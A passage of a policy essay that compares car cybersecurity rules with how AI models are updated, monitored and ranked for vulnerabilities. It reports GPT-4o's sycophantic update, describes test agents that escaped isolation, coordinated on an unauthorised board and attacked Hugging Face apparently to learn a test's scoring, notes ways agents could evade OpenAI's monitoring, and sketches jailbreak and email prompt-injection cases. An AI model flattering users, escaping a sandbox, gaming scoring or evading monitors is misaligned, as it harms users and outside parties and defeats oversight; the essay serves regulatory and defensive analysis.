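- **Filters.** A looser filter lets through requests that the model itself may handle badly, and a stricter one may block harmless work.
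- **Tools.** A model that gains access to email can suddenly do damage through a prompt injection.
- **Reasoning budget.** This is the amount of intermediate text a model may generate before it answers. A larger budget often improves results on difficult tasks, and some of those tasks may be dangerous.

All five would probably count as software updates under R156, because its definition includes configuration parameters. R156's question of whether earlier test results still cover the modified product is harder to answer for AI models. An engineer can often show that a change to the steering software doesn't affect the brakes, but nobody can yet show that a change to a model's weights leaves its other behaviour unaffected, since one set of parameters produces all of it. Taken literally, R156 would therefore require a full assessment of every retrained model.

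### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had given it five major updates since its launch a year earlier (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*), but users saw the same name throughout. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI meant the April update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective".

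The update, which reached users on 25 April, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Free users had the old model back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

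Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined badly. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Together, these changes may have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

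A rule modelled on R156 would have improved the records by requiring OpenAI to write down the purpose of the update, the functions it might affect and the reason for not notifying anyone. It might not have stopped the release, because a company that expects a subtle change will probably conclude that no reassessment is needed. Even a compulsory repeat of all earlier tests would have missed the problem, since none of them measured it.

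OpenAI limited the harm from the GPT-4o update by withdrawing it quickly, which was possible because the previous version was still ready to run. R156 has a related requirement for wireless updates. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. This requirement covers failed installations, but the GPT-4o update installed correctly. An AI rule would need to require a usable earlier version for when a new one runs correctly as software but behaves badly.

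### Frequent updates and yearly audits

Vehicle authorities carry out checks much less often than AI developers can update their models. OpenAI made all five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, so all of them could have fallen between two of Italy's annual audits. A developer that released a new version every two weeks would release about 26 between audits and about 78 during the three-year life of a certificate.

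Most of those versions might be minor, but an authority that examined only one a year could easily miss the one that mattered.

A new name for each release would at least make the changes visible. GPT-4o changed without a new name, so outsiders had to notice the change for themselves. Names are therefore a poor basis for a legal duty, especially since developers choose them.

### One model, many versions in EU law

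The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models identify a model by its large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, rather than by its name. In the Commission's view, the model's lifecycle begins with that run and includes everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Five successive versions of GPT-4o built on one pre-training run would therefore legally count as one model.

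This definition resembles R155's definition of a vehicle type and has the same advantage. A developer cannot escape its duties by renaming a model, and it does not have to start over after each round of training. But a definition this broad leaves open when the developer must reassess the model, which matters because later training can change a model's abilities a great deal.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models fills part of the gap. Developers that sign it must update their model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power to answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. A developer that changes a model deliberately must finish the new assessment and the updated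 report before releasing the change.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report for a model that has not changed, that a more capable model will replace within a month, or that qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

California's SB 53 is vaguer. It requires a release report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but does not define "substantially modified."

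The Code is closer to R156 than any other AI rule is, and it covers changes to tools and reasoning budgets as well as training. Its weak point is the word "materially", because the developer judges what is material before doing the assessment. OpenAI's experience shows that this judgement can be badly wrong. The Code also focuses on severe, large-scale risks, so an update like the one to GPT-4o might not require a new report even if the developer understood its effects.

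### Three possible triggers

A legislator who wants a firmer test than "material" could make the need for a new assessment depend on the kind of change, the computing power added, or the measured effect.

A rule based on the kind of change might require a new assessment when the weights change or the model gains a new tool, but only require the developer to record edits to the system prompt. Everyone would know in advance which procedure applied, and an auditor could check this from the developer's logs. But the kind of change is a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours, so a careless edit could presumably do harm just as quickly. The rule could also make security worse. If retraining required a long assessment and adding a filter did not, developers would add filters even where retraining would be the better fix.

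Computing power is easier to measure than behaviour, and developers track it anyway. The Commission's guidelines already use it to decide when an outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, with a threshold of one third of the original training compute. A threshold that high would catch few of the developer's own updates. Adjusting a model's personality generally takes a small fraction of the original compute, and connecting it to a user's email takes no training. A lower threshold would catch many harmless updates and still miss the email connection. The rule would also have to add up successive rounds of training, or a developer could avoid assessment by splitting a large change into small ones.

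The most direct way to decide whether an update needs a new assessment is to measure how much it changes the model's test results. The developer would run a fixed set of tests on every update and reassess the model fully if any result moved by more than a set margin. Many tests of AI models are themselves software, so repeating them costs far less than repeating a crash test. But the tests detect only what somebody thought to measure, and developers may train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on them. Results also vary from run to run, so a margin wide enough to avoid false alarms would miss some real changes.

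None of these would be adequate alone, but measured change is the best main trigger. The tests should include attacks that worked on earlier versions, so that an update cannot reopen an old vulnerability unnoticed. Each update should be compared with the last version that went through a full assessment, as in R156, because small changes in the same direction can add up. A new tool or a much larger reasoning budget should lead to reassessment whatever the scores, since the old tests may never have covered the model's new abilities. Reassessing at a fixed interval, such as the Code's six months, would catch some of the changes that these triggers miss.

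The developer would still decide most cases. The regulator would need R156's power to examine updates that the developer chose not to report, and it should be able to add its own tests. After April 2025, for example, a regulator would have added a test for sycophancy.

### An RXSWIN for hosted models

Identifying an open-weight model is fairly simple, because anyone who has the file can calculate its checksum. A hosted model is harder to identify. Developers often sell dated versions to programmers, but a consumer product may keep one name through many changes and run in several configurations at once. On 29 April 2025, some ChatGPT users had been moved back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, while others still had the newer one.

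Modelling such an identifier on the RXSWIN would help keep it manageable, because the visible number would change only after an update that required reassessment. A register would list every combination of weights, system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning budget that the developer had run under that number, with checksums and dates. A researcher who found a jailbreak could then report which assessed version it worked on, and the developer could look up the exact configuration.

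Vehicle law gives each regulation its own number, so a steering update leaves the braking number unchanged. Separate numbers would make little sense for AI models, because a round of training may affect both a model's resistance to jailbreaks and its advice on medicines. One number for the whole configuration would be more accurate.

Verification would be weaker than for cars. An inspector can connect to a vehicle's diagnostic port and examine its software, whereas the user of a hosted model sees only the answers and whatever number the developer sends with them. An auditor with access to the servers could compare the checksums with the register, but the law would have to guarantee that access. Even then, an identifier would not reflect everything that affects the model's behaviour. Two users of the same version may get different behaviour because the product remembers their earlier conversations,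 and an outside website the model reads may change without the developer knowing.

The register would still be useful despite these gaps. Developers already need to know what they are running to be able to withdraw it, so most of the register should exist in some form. The identifier would be worth requiring even if models needed no approval before release, because vulnerability reports are much harder to act on when nobody knows which version they concern.

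## Watching for vulnerabilities in use

After approval, a manufacturer must keep looking for attacks and new vulnerabilities in the cars its customers drive. R155 sets requirements for this monitoring for both the company's security management system and the vehicle, which has to supply much of the data.

### The monitoring duty in R155

Paragraph 7.2.2.4 of UNECE's current text requires monitoring to be "continual" and to include vehicles after their first registration. The manufacturer must be able to detect threats, vulnerabilities and attacks from vehicle data and vehicle logs, so only following the security news would not be enough. It must also check whether its existing protective measures still work against newly discovered threats (7.2.2.2(g)).

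Each vehicle type needs measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and let analysts reconstruct an attack (7.3.7). Before granting approval, the authority checks that the manufacturer has arranged for suitable logs (5.1.1). Manufacturers therefore have to plan their monitoring while designing the car, when extra memory or another sensor is still fairly cheap to add.

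R155 does not specify how many cars must send data, how often, or how long anyone must keep the logs. UNECE's interpretation document, which the Italian guidelines reproduce, settles a few points:

- Monitoring applies to all the manufacturer's registered vehicles within the scope of its management system, and it should also use outside sources such as social media.
- Detection does not have to happen in the car. The manufacturer can place it on its own servers or in the mobile network.
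- The car may keep its logs in a circular buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest. This saves memory, but the traces of an attack may be gone if nobody notices it in time.

An Italian auditor must treat the requirement as unmet if the manufacturer has no source of information about threats, does not prioritise security alerts, or employs monitoring staff without the right skills. To meet it in full, the manufacturer must also know how effective its monitoring is, for example by tracking how many security problems it helps to find. A rule for AI developers should include this criterion, because a monitoring system that raises no alarms may be missing attacks.

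### How a report becomes a known weakness

R155 leaves the method to the manufacturer. Most follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cyber security engineering in road vehicles. Clause 8.3 of the standard covers the gathering of information and clause 8.4 its evaluation, as Grimm (2026), in *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, explains:

1. The manufacturer selects its sources. Internal ones include earlier risk assessments and repair data, and external ones include researchers, suppliers, customers and governments.
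2. It defines triggers, such as keywords, that pick out the relevant items.
3. An item that matches a trigger becomes a cybersecurity event.
4. Staff evaluate the event to see whether it reveals a weakness, meaning a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour.

A separate analysis then determines whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, which would make it a vulnerability.

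If a researcher publishes a flaw in a Bluetooth chip and the chip's name is among the triggers, the publication becomes an event, and engineers look up which vehicle types contain the chip. But if a supplier built the chip into a larger unit without telling the manufacturer, the chip's name will not be among the triggers, and the process stops at the second step.

Information about vulnerabilities in products that other companies make for use with cars, such as chargers and plug-in trackers, is especially likely to get lost. In *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, Medam (2026) traced seven past cases through the rules. The cases suggest that the information stops inside the vehicle manufacturer, either because its inventory or triggers do not include the product or because it has no basis for judging whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Medam also found no provision that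 obliges the product's maker to inform the vehicle manufacturer. Only a contract between the two companies can create a defined route for sharing information in both directions.

The standard is also less developed for vehicles in use than for vehicles in design. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (2023) observes that the industry has concentrated on risk assessment during development and given less attention to handling vulnerabilities and incidents. Grimm proposes using the most critical attack paths in the risk assessment to determine what the car has to record. AI developers could use their pre-release tests in the same way. If testers find that a model can give dangerous help with biology, the developer should have a detector for such requests running on the first day of public use.

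### The sources manufacturers use

Data from cars still plays a fairly small role in vulnerability monitoring. In industry surveys that Grimm cites, the most common source of vulnerability information in 2023 was the manufacturers' own development documents. By 2024, vulnerability databases and suppliers had overtaken them, while use of in-vehicle data was growing only slowly. Companies that rated their own security as very mature used vehicle data twice as often as others and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) three times as often. In 2023, 71% of the organisations surveyed had a cyber security policy, but only 45% had dedicated roles for security after production.

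Larger manufacturers bring the information together in a vehicle security operations centre, which they or a contractor run. Grimm describes a common arrangement with three levels of staff. Analysts at the first level discard false alarms and rank the rest, those at the second investigate incidents and plan a response, and the most experienced take the hardest cases and search for threats that have not yet set off an alarm. The centre may have to watch millions of cars around the clock for many years, including cars whose owners have modified them.

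*Cyber Situational Awareness in Vehicle Security Operations*, by Grimm, Zink and colleagues, describes a design in which software in the car stores and filters data before sending it, because the mobile connection is too limited to send everything the car records. The centre can adjust the filter when it needs more detail. The design also records the driving situation, since an unusual manoeuvre can produce messages on the car's internal network that look like an attack.

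Many attacks start outside the car. Upstream, a company that sells vehicle monitoring, found that about 80% of the real-world incidents it analysed for 2023 were long-range remote attacks, according to Grimm. The most common route was through the servers that communicate with the cars. A manufacturer can monitor these servers directly, much as an AI developer can monitor its own.

Competitors share information through Auto-ISAC, an industry centre that began work in 2016 on NHTSA's initiative. Japan has had its own since 2021. Membership is restricted so that companies can share details that would be dangerous or embarrassing to publish, such as unfixed vulnerabilities. The US government's *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for a similar centre for AI. The case for one is strong because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

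Public vulnerability databases are less useful for AI models than for cars. The main one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known flaw in a product an identification number. It can include prompt injection flaws, such as one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that received a number in 2025. But jailbreaks rarely get an entry, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a separate jailbreak.

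### Privacy and log analysis

Vehicle logs can reveal where people live, work and worship. R155 therefore requires that the analysis of vehicle data respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent". The regulation does not override national or regional privacy law. The clause refers to paragraph 1.3, but that paragraph now deals with replacement parts, and the provision on privacy law is in 1.2.

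The regulation contains no guidance on how to reconcile this limit with the duty to monitor. If many owners refuse consent, the manufacturer may lose the logs it needs to recognise an attack that affects only a few cars. Grimm notes that differences in data protection law may lead a manufacturer to run several operations centres around the world, which makes it harder to see the whole fleet at once.

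Collecting the data also gives attackers a new target. Hegyi and Erdődi describe a late 2024 leak at Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, that exposed precise location data for about 800,000 electric cars. They also found that most vehicle security standards pay little attention to privacy.

Monitoring raises privacy problems that are at least as serious for AI models as for vehicles. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in confidential code. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their requests. A monitoring duty that banned such contracts would lead customers to leave or switch to open-weight models, whose copies send no data back to the developer. A better rule would let automated detectors examine each request as it arrives and store only what they flag, with limits on who may read it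 and for how long.

### How AI developers monitor use

The filters that developers place around a model, also called classifiers, can detect misuse as well as block it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested them with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. With classifiers, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and used almost a quarter more computing power. In a later public challenge, 339 people tried to get past the classifiers. Four passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that worked on every level.

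The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses two stages. A classifier that needs little compute examines all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This cut the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

Classifiers find only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought to define. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns without a fixed list. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, the system groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups large enough to conceal individuals. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also exposed false alarms, such as requests for help with CVs and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

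OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days establishing its extent, and banned the accounts. Such reports help other developers, but each company chooses which cases to publish, so the reports give little indication of how much misuse goes undetected.

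### Reports from outside researchers

Much of what is known about car vulnerabilities comes from people who do not work for the manufacturer, and the same is true of AI models. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), argued that the reporting of AI flaws was far behind software security. A researcher who found a flaw often didn't know whom to tell, could lose the account used for the test, and had no easy way to warn other developers whose models had the same flaw. They made three proposals:

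- a standard form for flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers
- disclosure programmes at every major developer that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action
- a shared system that passes each report to everyone it may affect

The third proposal would address the gap that Medam describes for cars, where a charger company may never warn the carmaker. Similarly, a jailbreak report sent to one developer may never reach the others.

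The second proposal has made the most progress. The EU's Code of Practice, published four months later, commits signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research, which its customers can adopt.

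Bug bounties for AI models are often narrow. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that would get answers to dangerous questions, mainly about biology and chemistry. These programmes concentrated effort on the most serious risks, but they did not cover reports that a model gave harmful advice to teenagers. A legal duty should at least require developers to provide one address for reporting flaws of every kind and to acknowledge each report.

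### Is a hosted model easier to watch than a fleet?

Data is easier to collect from a hosted model than from a car. All traffic to the model passes through its developer's servers, so monitoring does not depend on a mobile connection or a small onboard memory, as it does in a car. The developer can also apply a new detector to every user on the same day.

Interpreting the data is much harder. Messages on a car's internal network follow a specification, so software can often recognise one that comes at the wrong time or has an impossible value. Requests to an AI model are in ordinary language and have no such specification. A nursing student and a poisoner may ask how a toxin affects the body in the same words. The spies in Anthropic's report split their work into small tasks that looked innocent and claimed to be testing security for a legitimate firm, which real customers do every day.

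The rarity of harmful requests makes this worse. Assume that one request in 100,000 is harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. For ten million requests, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The detector misses only one harmful request, but only about one in a hundred of its alarms is real (99 of roughly 10,100). If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

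The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with an alarm. If the system only blocks one answer, a false alarm is a nuisance, and a rate of 0.1% may be tolerable. If it closes an account or leads to a call to the police, 99 innocent people would suffer for every guilty one.

Developers can improve these odds by checking alarms a second time. If a more careful classifier keeps 99% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 98 real and 500 false alarms remain, so roughly one in six is real. Staff could read these 600 or so conversations but would struggle to read the original 10,000.

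Counting alarms per account helps even more. Suppose the ten million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and ten of these accounts send ten harmful requests apiece. If false alarms occur at random, only about 15 innocent accounts will have three or more alarms. All ten harmful accounts will almost certainly reach that number, so about 40% of the flagged accounts will be harmful. In practice, false alarms cluster in the accounts of people such as toxicologists, whose legitimate work repeatedly sets off the detector, and a careful attacker will spread harmful requests over many accounts.

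Carmakers also have to deal with false alarms, but on a smaller scale. In a fleet of a million cars, one false alarm per car per year would mean about 2,700 a day. But the driving situation can explain many of these alarms, and an engineer can often check a suspicious message against the car's design. An AI developer usually cannot find out who is asking a question or what they will do with the answer.

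Both claims are therefore right about different parts of monitoring. A rule for AI should require the developer to measure how much its detectors miss and how often they are wrong, and to have enough trained people to examine what is left. Proof that a developer scans all its traffic should not be enough, since that is the easy part.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act also requires monitoring after sale. The provider of a high-risk AI system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must have a written plan for this, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

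The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which are those used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general model, the duty falls on the provider of the tool, who may see little of what happens inside the model.

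Article 72 is also less specific than R155 about security. It doesn't mention detecting attacks from logs, although other articles require high-risk systems to keep logs and resist attacks. Much of the data has to come from the businesses that use the system.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed areas and in August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

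For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is more relevant. Its signatories agree to monitor their models after release, and it suggests methods such as user reports, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Like R155, the Code combines internal and external sources, but it covers only severe risks.

### When monitoring should begin

R155's monitoring rules mainly cover approved vehicles. This makes sense for cars, because a prototype on a test track can hurt few people and cannot leave by itself. But clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 applies throughout a vehicle's life, including development, since a newly discovered weakness may affect an unfinished design.

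An AI model can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

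A duty tied to public release would have missed all of this. The agents were working on a test and had no customers, so there were no user complaints or customer traffic to check. The victim was another company that had no part in the test. Article 72 would not have helped either, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

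Researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it, according to METR's October 2026 report. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained using rewards. The company now monitors all such runs and all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced.

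Some AI rules already apply before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks, and the Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. But neither specifies what a developer must record or monitor during a test.

A clearer starting point would be when a frontier model can first affect anything outside a sealed test environment, for example through internet access, company computers or use by staff. The duty should also apply whenever a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, even if the developer believes the environment is sealed, because the agents at Hugging Face were meant to be isolated. Small experiments with weak models could remain exempt.

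This earlier duty would be easier to meet in some respects than monitoring the public. The traffic is the developer's own, so privacy is much less of an obstacle, and dangerous behaviour may be common enough in such tests for alarms to be worth reading. But the agents may try to avoid detection. R155's threat list already includes attempts to circumvent monitoring and the deletion of event logs, and an AI rule should treat the model under test as a possible source of both. The developer would have to store the logs where the model cannot alter them.

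## Ranking vulnerabilities and deciding which need action

A manufacturer that monitors its cars well will find more weaknesses than it can fix at once. Paragraph 7.2.2.3 of R155 requires it to mitigate, within a reasonable time, only the threats and vulnerabilities "which require a response from the vehicle manufacturer". The ranking therefore determines which flaws it must mitigate, and a flaw below the threshold can lawfully stay in the car.

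R155 sets no threshold for acceptable risk. In UNECE's text, a risk assessment ends with a comparison against "risk criteria" that show whether a risk is acceptable, and the manufacturer chooses those criteria. Authorities can influence the choice mainly through the audit. *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024), guidance from India's vehicle-testing centre ICAT on a national standard with the same wording, calls for clear criteria in place of individual judgement and a remaining risk within the manufacturer's declared tolerance. The ranking must also set the deadline for each response. A company fails if its results are too bulky and unranked for managers to use in making decisions.

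### From weakness to risk value

Clause 8.5 of ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to give a reason when they conclude that a weakness is not a vulnerability, according to *ISO/SAE 21434标准要求梳理及翻译*, a Chinese compilation of the standard's requirements. For each vulnerability, the manufacturer can either assess and treat the risk until no unreasonable risk remains, or skip the assessment and remove the flaw with an available remedy, which saves work when the fix takes less effort than the analysis.

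*Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* points out that "triage" in the standard means only filtering out irrelevant information, whereas in IT security it means giving the worst cases the most attention. The ranking takes place in the standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

In a TARA, engineers describe what could go wrong for road users and how an attacker could bring it about. They rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They rate the feasibility of the attack from very low to high, using the easiest path if there are several. A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies may design their own, but many use the standard's example, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*:

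| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard illustrates this with headlamps. An attacker who gets in through Bluetooth and switches them off at night could cause a crash, so the impact is severe. Combined with medium feasibility, this gives a risk value of 4. An attack that leaves the lights stuck on low beam has moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

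The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The matrix does not determine which, so each company needs its own cut-off. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent every threat scenario at level 3 or above to penetration testing, in which testers attack the real system. For one vehicle network, 37 of 101 scenarios met that cut-off. A cut-off at level 4 would have sent 20.

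### A remote attack and a physical one

One of the cars that Yang and colleagues tested stored certificates and private keys in its telematics unit, which connects the car to the manufacturer's servers. The testers used these credentials to intercept an update and replace it with their own. The car's controller installed it even though the integrity check had failed. The testers rated the attack's feasibility as medium and its impact as severe, which gives a risk value of 4 in the standard's matrix.

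For comparison, *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) rates an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip as it checks whether an update is genuine. The rating uses one of the standard's three example methods, which adds up points for the effort required. A sum of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The last row of the table assumes a severe impact.

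| Factor | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower, someone else's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 17 (up to six months) | 1 (up to a week) | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum and feasibility | 27, very low | 11, high | 21, low |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 | 3 |

At first, the telematics flaw ranks well above the physical attack. The physical attack moves ahead once somebody publishes the method, because anyone with a unit of the same type can then repeat it in days. If the attacker has to remove and reinstall a part of someone else's car unnoticed, the physical attack falls back to 3, even though the chip is the same in all three columns.

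The choice of method matters just as much. The standard's two simpler examples rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility. Yang and colleagues tested another car by connecting to a debug port left over from development, and rated the attack as high in feasibility and major in impact, which gives a value of 4. Under either simpler method, the same attack would get 1. A manufacturer could therefore move a flaw from "fix" to "ignore" by switching methods, without changing the car, and an authority that checks only the final values would not notice.

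The matrix also doesn't account for the number of vehicles at risk. Breier and Hou note that the simpler methods give an open debug port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet the same rating as a key inside an evaluated secure chip. They propose asking separately whether an attack reaches beyond one car. If it does and the impact is major or severe, the manufacturer would need test results to claim that the attack is difficult. AI rules could use the same principle, since an attack on a hosted model usually works for every user at once.

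### Why a high CVSS score can mislead

Most published software flaws have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. In *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9*, Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter (2026) found that 12.8% of 245,456 flaws recorded between 2009 and 2024 were critical.

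The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much this compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected system. In version 3.1, exploitability is 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*, where the factors represent the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges needed and any action by the user. The maximum is 3.89 for a network attack and 0.91 for a physical one. The formula does not account for what the component does in a particular car or what separates it from the brakes.

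Ranking by CVSS score alone would have put two of the cars that Yang and colleagues tested in the wrong order. In Car A, the gateway between the internal networks ran an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL, with a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database scores at 9.8. To attack the door controls, the testers also had to extract the door controller's software, defeat its authentication and take over the infotainment system. They rated the risk as 3. Car B had a newer OpenSSL without this flaw, but its gateway had an exposed debug port and a lower-scoring flaw in Linux, and they rated its risk higher, at 4.

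Basu and Staron conducted the largest study of the trend, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). They searched the national database for automotive terms, starting with 172 keywords, and removed false matches by hand, such as a description that used "vehicle" as a metaphor. They assigned the remaining 1,663 vulnerabilities, which dated from January 2018 to September 2024, to eight parts of the automotive system.

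The average CVSS score ranged from 7.19 (2024) to 8.08 (2019), so it was in the "high" band every year. Because the average vulnerability is rated "high", that rating is of little use for deciding which ones to fix first.

The yearly total of flaws fell from about 360 in 2019, when many Qualcomm chips were affected, to about 170 in 2023. Over the same period, flaws in embedded chips fell from 334 to 22, while those in external applications, such as charging and car rental software, rose from 3 to 53. SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, became much more frequent. Such a flaw can score very high and expose thousands of customers' data without giving the attacker any control over a car.

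Part of the decline may reflect how Basu and Staron built their sample. A chip flaw whose description does not mention cars would not appear in a keyword search, even if the chip is in millions of them. They acknowledge that they may have missed some vulnerabilities and that another version of CVSS could have given different results.

### A jailbreak and a prompt injection in the vehicle matrix

A chatbot jailbreak and a prompt injection against an assistant with access to email are both vulnerabilities in hosted AI products. The jailbreak is a paragraph that any user can paste in front of a question to get answers about weapons, drugs or fraud. The prompt injection is a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward the victim's other messages to the attacker.

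On the points scale above, copying the jailbreak takes no time, skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, so the sum is 0 and the feasibility is high. Even if discovering it took an expert a month, the sum would be only 10 and the feasibility would still be high. The injection might get 5 points: 1 for a week's work, 3 for moderate skill and 1 for easy access, because anyone can send an email. Feasibility therefore hardly distinguishes the two cases, and the same will be true of most attacks on hosted models.

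*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the vehicle standard to battery storage systems, ranks threats by impact alone because rating feasibility requires site data, which a general method does not have. This is cautious, but it means all 37 of the paper's threat entries require treatment. AI developers need a ranking that distinguishes levels of impact more finely.

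The impact of the injection depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only summarise messages, a hidden instruction may produce a misleading summary, which is perhaps a moderate impact with a risk value of 3. If it can send email without asking, the injection could cause a major privacy breach, and the value is 4. Access to payments or company systems could raise the value to 5.

The main issue with the jailbreak is how much its answers add to what is otherwise available. Breier and Hou's rule is that an attack path adds no risk if an easier path that nobody can close leads to the same damage. By this rule, the jailbreak adds little if an open-weight model gives the same help without refusing. But the rule holds only if the consequences are the same, so a developer cannot use a weaker open model to excuse a jailbreak of a much stronger one.

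The quality of the answers needs testing too. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) found that some jailbreaks got past the safeguards but reduced the model's accuracy on test mathematics problems by up to 92%. A jailbreak that produces confident but wrong answers about toxins is less serious than its success rate suggests. If the answers give real help towards a mass-casualty weapon, the impact is severe and the risk value is 5.

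A vulnerability's breadth affects its ranking because a TARA rates one scenario at a time. A jailbreak that works on twenty topics could appear as twenty separate entries, each handled by a different team. The developer should record it as one vulnerability, rate it by its highest-risk topic and list the other topics.

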